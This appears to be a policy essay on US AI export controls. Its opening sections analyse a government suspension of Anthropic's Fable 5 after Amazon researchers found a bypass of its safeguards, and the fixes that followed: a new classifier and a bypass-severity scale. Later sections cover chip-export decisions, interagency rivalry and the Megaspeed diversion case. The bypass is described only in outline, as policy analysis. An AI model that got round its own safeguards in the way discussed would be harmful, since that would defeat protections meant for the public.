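Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It had received only verbal evidence from the government, though it had seen a report that it believed was the basis of the order. On 30 June, Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

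This is the foreign-availability argument applied to a model. If a Chinese model can do the same thing, denying foreigners Fable's help with it achieves nothing. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but other laboratories could repeat the test if they had Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning went against an obvious financial interest.

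The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got the model to do. Officials may have been more worried about what someone else would get it to do next, since the same safeguards restricted access to the abilities of Mythos 5. How much a small failure should add to that worry depends on how common small failures are.

Suppose officials initially see a 10 percent chance that Fable's safeguards have a serious hole. If there is a serious hole, researchers have a 90 percent chance of finding at least a minor bypass within days. If they would also have a 60 percent chance of finding a bypass that quickly in a model with no serious hole, then finding one in Fable raises the chance of a serious hole only to 14 percent (0.09/0.63). If that 60 percent were 10 percent instead, finding a bypass would raise the chance of a serious hole to 50 percent (0.09/0.18).

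Anthropic was in effect arguing for the lower figure when it said that every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps. It also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official could reply that, despite this testing, Amazon found something within about two days of the release. The public evidence isn't enough to tell how unusual that is. Even an official who accepted the lower figure, 14 percent, could decide it was too high for a model with these abilities.

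### What changed by 1 July

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed named partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Mythos 5 came back before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. That is reasonable if officials trusted the users, because they then had less need to trust the safeguards. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

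In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also stopped more harmless requests during routine programming. The 99 percent figure applies only to that technique, not to techniques that no one has found yet.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. Officials and the company had no agreed scale of this kind in June. The draft rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work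 an attack would still need, and how easily others could learn the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, based on Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

These changes fit some of the official explanations better than others. If Amazon's technique was the problem, the new classifier dealt with it. If officials had lost trust in the company, its promises may have restored some of that trust. But if the danger was that a model as capable as Mythos was available at all, little had changed, because Anthropic reported no reduction in the model's underlying abilities. Nothing in Anthropic's account of the settlement concerns suspected Chinese use.

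### Who made the assessment

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. According to S&P Global, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI. He added that the government makes independent assessments of the risks of leading models.

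Kessler's general statement may well be true, but it does not show what CAISI had found about Fable by 12 June. The only report of CAISI's verdict comes from Anthropic, which said on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had reached that view of the old safeguards before the order, either Lutnick did not receive it or he gave other considerations more weight. CAISI may also have done the tests afterwards, or thought the safeguards strong but not strong enough for this model. Only a favourable finding that never reached Lutnick would clearly be distortion. Dated test results and the memo that went to him would help to show which happened.

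Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required, because is-informed letters don't need formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. Several senior officials outside Commerce took part by conference call, including Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, but in a review each department must give written reasons for an objection. An emergency may leave no time for that beforehand. A review could still have followed within days while the order remained in force, but Kessler didn't describe one.

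Members of both parties criticised the bureau's approach. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly came as private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

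### Voluntary testing and secret results

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had issued an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days early and work with officials to choose trusted partners for the first releases. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow this path.

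Anthropic had followed much of the executive order's voluntary process. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), another law firm's note, says that the company gave the government a preview of the model shortly after the order and worked with officials to reduce the risks, and asks how voluntary the process really is. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June letter amounted to the compulsory approval that the order had disclaimed, with even less process. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That made the treatment of the two companies more alike, but other companies still could not tell from it what they would have to do to pass.

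If a department doesn't respond in a licence case, that counts as no objection, but a developer that shares its model under the voluntary framework can't safely conclude anything from silence. The Information reported in early November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot compare a decision with the standard officials meant to apply.

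The framework would not remove the government's dependence on developers even if officials published it. Testers need the developer to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do without them, and they often need the developer's engineers to explain odd results. Government staff can gain some independence by choosing the tasks and scoring the answers themselves, but the developer still decides whether to hand over its newest version and how early. A developer has a reason to share less if it expects a 90-minute deadline after an awkward finding. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, whom Nolan quotes, warned that the June order could make laboratories less open with the government.

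Some secrecy is justified, because a full report on a bypass could help attackers use it. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge an order like the one of 12 June. They would see the same short letter, company objection, repair and quiet restoration whether the order was sound or officials had misread a minor finding. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but its main argument was that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. A court could accept that argument without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

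### Accusations of distillation

Distillation could give Commerce its best argument for treating online access as an export, because it lets a customer copy a model's abilities by questioning it, not just get answers. Harvard Law Review expects the department to argue this and notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of systematically distilling its models. Semafor raised the possibility that China could copy Mythos this way.

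An accusation that a laboratory trained its model on answers from another developer's model combines several claims. The developer can show from its records that a group of accounts asked an unusual number of similar questions. Tying the accounts to a particular laboratory is harder, because customers may use false names or buy access through resellers. The laboratory's staff know whether it then trained a model on the answers, but the developer can only infer this. Similar wording in the two models is weak evidence, because a laboratory that trains on public web pages will pick up text that other people generated with the developer's model.

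The size of the effect is the hardest part to establish. If a rival collected ten million answers averaging 1,000 tokens each, the total would be 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used to train a model on 15 trillion. The copying could still matter a lot, because developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples late in training to teach a model particular skills. To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same model with and without the disputed answers, and only the accused laboratory could easily do that. The number of answers collected is therefore some evidence of the rival's conduct, but it gives policymakers little basis for estimating how far behind the rival would be without them.

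The legal argument also has weaknesses. Harvard Law Review compares a model's answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can sometimes recover the source code from object code, but the export rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, ordinary access to a model would not count as a transfer of the model just because distillation is possible.

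Neither of the legal grounds that Mayer Brown lists for the June order mentions distillation. If the government relied on distillation in a future case, the evidence would also affect how broad a restriction was justified. Anthropic already prohibited use from China, so anyone copying its models from there would have had to get around that ban. Better checks on suspicious accounts would address that problem directly, whereas the June order also cut off users in allied countries whom nobody had accused of copying.

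## Competing assessments and inconsistent policy

In June 2026 the US government cut off Anthropic's users in allied countries overnight, although BIS had by then licensed hundreds of thousands of AI chips for China. An official could reasonably have supported both decisions, believing that a model with unusual hacking abilities was an urgent danger and that two-year-old chips were a slower one. Policy is inconsistent when no single set of aims and factual beliefs would justify all the decisions, and no event between them explains the difference.

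### Good reasons for a reversal

A government may reverse a policy because it has learned something new. If analysts found that a rival had doubled its chip output, an export control that made sense in January might be pointless by June.

A government may also reverse a policy as part of a bargain. The Affiliates Rule of 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own by half or more. BIS then suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 under an agreement with China, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. BIS could do this without believing that the affiliates had become safer, and it said it would keep evaluating the security interests at stake. A new goal can also explain a reversal, for instance if officials stop trying to keep China's AI industry small and try to keep it dependent on American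 suppliers.

Outsiders can look for evidence of why a policy changed. If officials learned something, they should have a new estimate. If they made a bargain, the other side should have conceded something, and if they adopted a new goal, it should affect their later decisions too. Officials have a reason to blur these explanations, since saying that a control never mattered is more comfortable than saying that they traded it away.

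### Why departments disagree

The political scientist Graham Allison gave the best-known account of such disagreements in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. In one of his models, a government's actions result from bargaining among officials with different jobs and unequal influence, and may not be what any of them wanted. Allison popularised the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's position on a policy depends on the job they hold.

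One reason officials disagree about export licenses is that they expect different amounts of blame for different mistakes. Suppose an official expects blame A for approving a buyer who diverts chips and blame B for refusing an honest one. If the probability of diversion is p, refusal carries less expected blame when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p is above B/(A + B). A Commerce official who hears from angry exporters every week might expect three times as much blame for a wrong refusal as for a wrong approval, and would refuse only when p is above 75 percent. A Defense official with the opposite worry would refuse above 25 percent. The two would disagree about every buyer between those thresholds, even after reading the same file.

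The departments usually work from different information. Commerce has the applicant's documents and takes calls from the companies, Defense has more military intelligence, and Energy can ask the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Their mandates also lead them to focus on different questions, so Energy may know exactly how a computer would help a weapons designer but very little about who else sells one.

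Allison's saying does not predict the disputes of 2025 and 2026 well. Before President Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025, the Secretary of State, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the US Trade Representative all opposed selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, according to Asia Business Daily's *Trump Considered Allowing Blackwell Exports*. Lutnick did not side with exporters then, but a year later he was reportedly resisting restrictions for fear of reviving the trade war, while Scott Bessent, who had led the trade talks with China, was pressing for them. Caputo and Curi trace the rivalry between the two men to the presidential transition, when both wanted to be Treasury Secretary.

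Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that Allison's approach understates presidents' responsibility, because a president appoints these officials and chooses which of them to hear. The objection applies strongly here, since Lutnick said in November 2025 that Trump himself would make the final decision on advanced chips for China after hearing from "lots of different advisers" (Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025)).

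### A contradiction that nobody holds

Policy can be inconsistent even if every department is consistent. Suppose the government refuses to export a chip if and only if it would help a foreign military and the buyer cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. Three departments give their views.

| | Would it help a foreign military? | Is it unavailable elsewhere? | Refuse the export? |
|---|---|---|---|
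| Commerce | Yes | No | No |
| State | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row except the bottom one follows the rule. In the bottom row, majorities accept each of the two reasons for refusal but reject refusal itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it must accept any consistent views from the members, count the members equally and treat every question in the same way.

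Three departments answering two yes-or-no questions can hold 64 combinations of views, six of which produce the contradiction. That would be about 9 percent of cases if all combinations were equally likely, which they surely are not. Adding a fourth department does not remove the problem. If Defense joins and agrees with State, each reason for refusal wins by three votes to one, but the vote on refusal itself is tied.

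The government can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the facts, which leads to refusal, or only on the outcome, which leads to approval. But voting on the facts tempts agencies to distort them. Commerce wants this export approved because it thinks the chip is available elsewhere. If it falsely voted that the chip would not help a military, that view would win by two votes to one and the export would go ahead. Voting on the outcome removes this temptation, but leaves officials with no agreed finding to apply to the next case.

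American licensing committees vote on the outcomes of license applications, while general rules often contain findings of fact about what a technology can do and which countries pose a risk. The government could therefore publish a rule stating that a chip is dangerous and hard to replace, and later approve its sale by majority vote, without any official changing position.

We do not know whether this has happened with AI chips, because the departments do not publish their votes or their views on each reason. In the best-known cases, no committee vote decided the outcome. Analysts would first need to rule out Krasner's simpler explanation, that the president listened to different people at different times.

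### The H20, the B30A and the H200

MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's briefing, compares the three Nvidia chips over which policy moved most in 2025.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | Decision on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | 96 | Restricted in April 2025, allowed in July |
| B30A | 30,000 | 4.0 | 144 | Refused in November 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 141 | Allowed in December 2025 |

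In April the Trump administration restricted the H20 and similar chips over fears that China would use them in more lethal weapons (The Washington Times, 2025). It relented in July, after Jensen Huang had met Trump at the White House, and in August it claimed 15 percent of the revenue. No public evidence suggests that anyone had revised the estimate of the military danger in the meantime, so new information about that danger is a poor explanation for the reversal.

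Bargaining is a better explanation. Lutnick said in July that the sales were part of an agreement over rare earths, which China had been withholding. He also argued that it was useful to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but that would be a reason to sell even if China offered nothing in return. Neither argument explains the revenue share, which takes money from Nvidia, wins nothing from Beijing and makes the chip no less useful to an army. If officials imposed the April restriction mainly to have something to trade, their warnings about weapons misled the public.

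The B30A is a scaled-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell design. *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reports that Trump wanted to discuss Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips when he met Xi, but decided against it after his aides objected. By a week later, the White House had told other agencies that it would not permit sales of the B30A, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025), which cites The Information. Nvidia had already given samples to Chinese customers.

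A government can coherently refuse the B30A in November and allow the H200 in December, even if the decisions look erratic, because the B30A has nearly twice the H200's processing performance and the H200 leads only in memory bandwidth. BIS drew a line between the two chips in January 2026, when it set the limit for case-by-case review at a TPP of 21,000.

The line matters less if China can buy as many of the weaker chips as it likes. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that warned against the sale, estimates in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that matching an American training cluster would cost a Chinese laboratory about 50 percent more with H200s and 20 percent more with B30As. Without exports or smuggling, it estimates, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between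 1.2 and 6.7 times. Unlimited B30A sales would leave the United States with at most four times as much as China, and possibly slightly less than China. These two ranges overlap so much that the quantity sold matters at least as much as the choice of chip.

The December approval is much harder to reconcile with the April restriction. In April officials treated a chip with a TPP of 2,400 as too dangerous to sell freely, and eight months later they accepted one more than six times as powerful. Their reported view of Huawei would count as learning if the estimates behind it were sound. The plan to keep China dependent would count as a new goal, and The Washington Times interpreted the decision as an attempt to improve relations with Beijing. An official applying the policy to the next chip would not know which of these explanations to follow.

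Cabinet members have since described the policy differently. In November 2026 Bessent said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not receive any Nvidia chips "above H100s", according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026). Trump had approved the H200 eleven months earlier. The H200 has no higher TPP than the H100 but over 40 percent more memory bandwidth, so whether Bessent was right depends on which measure he meant.

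### A smuggling case on the same day

On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, federal prosecutors in Texas held a press conference about a network that had smuggled H100s and H200s to China. *Operation Gatekeeper* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, lists the head of BIS's Dallas enforcement office among the participants. One part of the Commerce Department was therefore helping to publicize the seizure of these chips while another was working out how to license them.

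The prosecution and the approval are compatible, because a government can license a sale and still punish people who lie to avoid the licence requirement. A Houston businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of the chips with falsified shipping papers, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Officials cannot check the buyer if the papers describe AI chips as generic computer parts.

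The explanations are harder to reconcile. The US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called the chips "integral to modern military applications", while the White House had reportedly concluded that Huawei offered comparable systems. Both could be true, and the sale could still go ahead under the two-part rule for refusing exports, because Ganjei's claim concerns military use and the White House's concerns foreign availability. But Ganjei also said that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology", which would hardly be true if China could get equally good ones from Huawei.

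A prosecutor has reason to stress the importance of a seized cargo, while a president announcing a sale of the same product has reason to play it down. Neither statement is a careful assessment. Anyone deciding on a licence the next morning would have had two incompatible official descriptions of the product.

### Did Chinese subsidiaries need a licence?

The disagreement that became public in mid-2026 was about what the law had been. In November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to an operation in another country. Without this requirement, Alibaba could have bought restricted chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The AI Diffusion Rule later reorganised the licence requirements, and when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, it did not say what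 would happen to the older requirement for subsidiaries.

On 29 May 2026, people outside the administration wrote an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", which argued that the license requirement had lapsed. It spread quickly through the government. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS issued guidance stating that the requirement was still in force. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce the rule did not affect it. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) gives the contrary argument that the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations, so companies could wonder whether it had been suspended along with everything else there.

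Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that Trump's officials spent that week arguing about what their own policy had been for the past year. A BIS official said that the loophole had never existed and that any company that had shipped without a licence had broken the law. Other officials, and lawyers in the field, said privately that no licence had been legally required before that Sunday. The memo also claimed, without evidence, that BIS had confirmed the loophole to one company in a written opinion. The BIS official called this false but, when Hawkins asked about other written communications, said the agency was reviewing its records.

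Some companies had kept applying for licences to supply Alibaba in Malaysia. Nvidia told Hawkins that its partners had always acted as though no loophole existed. Nvidia's own direct shipments were under separate controls, so the question mattered mainly to firms that build its chips into servers. Nobody has shown that any company used the loophole.

FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from a think tank that favours stricter controls, treats the guidance as an admission of failure, but the guidance maintained that the requirement had applied throughout. FDD makes a better point about one concession in the guidance, which let companies that had bought chips without a licence keep using them until further notice. This is odd if the purchases were plainly illegal, though it would make sense if BIS knew that buyers had good reason to be confused.

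No one had decided to change the policy on subsidiaries, so learning, bargaining and new goals do not explain this episode. BIS had twice drafted rules that would have settled the question, but the administration had issued neither. Meanwhile, companies had to make what the law firm Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions" about compliance. The confusion could also have distorted later assessments. An analyst who estimated Chinese access to advanced chips by counting licences would have missed every sale by a company that thought it did not need a licence.

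### A rule that Commerce says it did not write

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide Chinese companies with a combined TPP above 12 million. That is about 760 H200s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Shortly before the rule appeared, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people who said the department was completing it. The article also noted that the move could help the department answer its critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely give accurate accounts of drafting in public, and a department proud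 of a rule would probably not begin by attributing it to a rival, though BIS may simply have been describing the drafting accurately.

It is therefore unclear who made the assessments in the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil depends on Lutnick's finding that they present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. If Treasury and the council supplied that finding, Lutnick endorsed an estimate that his own department had disclaimed. If BIS staff supplied it, the press release understates their role. Companies can challenge the finding by sending comments to BIS until 19 January 2027, and BIS would then have to defend or revise another agency's reasoning.

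The rule fits poorly with the H200 policy. A Chinese company may apply to buy thousands of H200s, but renting 800 of them in Malaysia now requires a licence for the data centre, even though an operator can cut off a tenant much more easily than the US government can recover a chip from China. Supporters of the rule could answer that foreign data centres also rent out Blackwell chips, which China cannot buy. That justifies the rule for Blackwells but not for H200s, unless BIS reviews applications for the two quite differently.

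The rule also left the legality of earlier deployments unsettled, and Morrison Foerster describe some of its statements on the question as "contestable". Before the rule appeared, officials had sometimes tried persuasion. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that they approached Oracle about cancelling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent. Jeffrey Kessler then said that Lutnick objected because a cancellation would halt the shipment of 100,000 advanced chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report on the new rule, quotes Trump as saying of the tension between Treasury and Commerce that he understood "both sides of it".

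### The case for rivalry

Some theorists think a president should want advisers to disagree. In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George argued for what he called multiple advocacy, where officials with different views make their strongest case in front of the president. He did not think ordinary bureaucratic rivalry would produce this on its own. The advocates need roughly equal information, staff and access, the president has to take part, and there must be time for argument and reply. Someone, usually the national security adviser, also has to keep the debate fair, which is difficult if that person is arguing for one side.

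The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a different reason in "Advocates" (1999). Unlike the theory of cheap talk, which concerns honesty, their theory concerns effort. Suppose an analyst can look for evidence that a chip would help an army, and for evidence that the buyer could get the chip elsewhere. Each search takes work and succeeds 40 percent of the time. The government refuses the export if only the first search succeeds, approves it if only the second does, and postpones the decision if both or neither succeed.

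The government cannot see how hard the analyst works, so it pays her a bonus when her evidence leads to a decision. One search gives her a 40 percent chance of the bonus. A second search raises it only to 48 percent (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because two successful searches cancel out, so she has little reason to do it. If the government instead hires two advocates and pays each only when that advocate's side wins, each search raises the searcher's chance of a bonus from zero to 24 percent. This gain is three times the 8 points the analyst gets from her second search, so a bonus a third of the size is enough to get both searches done.

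Departments resemble these advocates in some ways. Defense gets credit for finding a dangerous buyer, and Commerce for finding a sale that does no harm. But in the model, nobody can forge evidence, and the decision-maker sees whatever either side finds. If one department's report never leaves its own computer system, the president sees only the other department's findings, even though both did the work.

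October 2025 is the best recent example for George's side. Huang had made the case for selling Blackwell chips, and the president heard the opposing case before he met Xi, when it could still affect what he did. The two sides were unequal, however, since the reported advocates were most of the cabinet on one side and a company with a stake in the outcome on the other. George's other conditions have become harder to meet. The National Security Council lost most of its policy staff in 2025, and by 2026 Marco Rubio was both national security adviser and Secretary of State, so he was supposed to referee disputes that involved his own department. The 90 minutes Anthropic had in June 2026 left no time for a reply.

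### Vetoes, delays and a choice of forum

Rivalry also lets one department stop what the others want. Bessent complained about the delayed Megaspeed listing that "Commerce has the pen". Formally, Commerce has one vote on listings and no veto. But it schedules the meetings, drafts the notice and sends it for publication, and delaying these steps can have much the same effect as a veto.

Exporters complain about the State Department for a different reason. They say it attaches so many conditions to licences that an approval can amount to a refusal. This is plausible even if each condition is moderate. If three departments each add one condition that a buyer would accept 80 percent of the time, and the buyer judges each separately, the buyer will accept all three only 51 percent of the time, even though every department supported the sale. But companies that would profit from fewer conditions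 are not neutral judges of how many are excessive, and a condition that drives away a buyer who refuses inspections has worked as intended. Testing the complaint would require comparing State's conditions with the other departments' in each case and determining which risks each condition reduced.

Delay harms both sides of the argument. Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) attributed delays in sales that the president wanted to a lack of policy direction, along with staff losses. The same lack of direction left the subsidiary question open for a year, which worried people who wanted fewer sales.

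When several offices can decide a question, companies and officials have a reason to seek the friendliest one. Companies that expect objections from Defense can go to the president, as Nvidia did over the H20. Officials can use an is-informed letter to avoid the other departments, and Treasury wrote a remote-access rule and had BIS issue it. This forum shopping undermines the case for rivalry. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates improve a decision because they face the same judge. If each can choose its own judge, the government gets two well-argued but incompatible policies.

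### China's signals about the same chips

Chinese officials have also sent contradictory messages. Before Washington relaxed its controls in 2025, a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused it of "malicious attempts to blockade and keep down China". Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025) reports that Beijing discouraged companies from using such chips after Washington approved the H20. The Institute for Progress notes that regulators later banned H20 imports.

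Trump said in December 2025 that Xi had "responded positively" to his decision to allow Nvidia H200 shipments to China, but *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, a Reuters report carried by ARY News, noted that Beijing had told companies not to use American technology. Chinese state media suggested that the government might object to American conditions such as monitoring how buyers used the chips. Beijing later reportedly approved some purchases but left most of the licensed chips waiting in Hong Kong.

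A single strategy could explain much of this. *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) cites two people familiar with the Chinese market who said that China did not want to settle for the H20, which it expected domestic chips to match soon. One of them said that China would still consider the B30A. A government that thinks this way would complain about export controls, reject weak chips and hold out for strong ones, without contradicting itself. The H200 falls between the H20 and the B30A, so the same strategy would lead China to hesitate over it.

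The alternative is that the Chinese government is divided, much as Commerce and Treasury are in Washington. Internet companies such as ByteDance want computing power now, while officials in charge of industrial policy want customers for Huawei, and each group may have prevailed in different months. Foreigners have little evidence for choosing between these accounts because Chinese officials seldom describe their disagreements to reporters. American policy may look more confused than China's partly because so many American officials do describe theirs.

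## The Megaspeed case: evidence of diversion and the delay in acting on it

Megaspeed International, which rents out computing power from Singapore, began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. According to Bloomberg, it became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). American officials began investigating in 2024 whether it was passing chips to China, but BIS did not put it on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. The company says its business is lawful (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*). Prosecutors had announced no charges by early December.

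### Who knew what, and when

The Commerce and Justice Departments gave the official account in a joint statement, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November. Most of what outsiders know about the period after June 2025 comes from unnamed people who spoke to The New York Times. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces part of the Times report, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) arranges this and other press accounts by date. A few facts come from named people, such as Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who told lawmakers about an early request for records, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

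| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity | Official record |
| Late 2024 | American authorities ask Nvidia for records about Megaspeed | Named testimony (Teter) |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Official record |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Official record |
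| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive | Official record |
| August 2025 | Teter emails the investigators about the case, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS | Anonymous report |
| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help with its own inquiry | Press report citing officials |
| October 2025 | Officials brief President Trump about Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent | Anonymous report |
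| After June 2025 | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Official record |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its own work at Justice's request | Anonymous report |
| May 2026 | A classified memo about the same relationship goes to senior officials | Anonymous report |
| "For months" before November 2026 | Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative favour a listing | Named testimony (Bessent) |
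| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the listing of Megaspeed and six other companies | Official record |

The intelligence warnings bear on Megaspeed because the suspected agent had been one of its executives. According to the Times, Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed President Trump about her during the May 2026 trip to China. CNN reported the same account from one source, who may also have spoken to the Times. Asked on 9 November whether he had known at the time, Trump said, "No, I didn't hear about it then." If he is right, it would be a serious case of filtering, because the warning had reached several senior officials but not him. If the unnamed sources are right, he received the warning and decided himself how to respond.

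China has called the espionage claims smears. Even if they are true, a warning about an executive's loyalties is only a reason to look more closely at the company, and does not show where its chips went.

### Evidence that chips reached China

The official record does not show this either. The two departments said that agents had inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, but not what the agents found. Teter described a separate review of whether exported hardware had reached the customer and location named in the sales documents, but its result is not public. Nvidia may have stopped selling to Megaspeed because of something in its own files, or only as a precaution after BIS asked for them. American authorities had already asked Nvidia about Megaspeed when Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. However, a request for records proves little, and nobody has shown that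 Huang knew about the request.

Trade figures show that Megaspeed was large. Liang cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. According to Rogelberg's summary, The Information reported that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of chips to China over two years. Megaspeed could not have shipped more than it received, so if the second figure is right, Bloomberg's count missed nearly 40 percent of the hardware or more, unless much of it arrived later. The reporters may also have counted different things, since people easily describe a chip as "going to China" when it sits in a Malaysian data centre and serves a Chinese customer.

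Until the remote-access rule of November 2026, renting such a chip to a Chinese company generally did not require a licence, but moving it to China did. One would expect to see large purchases and Chinese money whether Megaspeed was diverting chips or running an ordinary cloud business for Chinese clients. BIS also listed Apex, an Alibaba-owned Singapore company that had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

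Other details are weak evidence of diversion. For example, Straits Times reporters found an interior design firm at the registered address of Megaspeed's parent company, Swiftdata. But many legitimate companies register an address where they do no work, and companies don't usually keep servers at such addresses.

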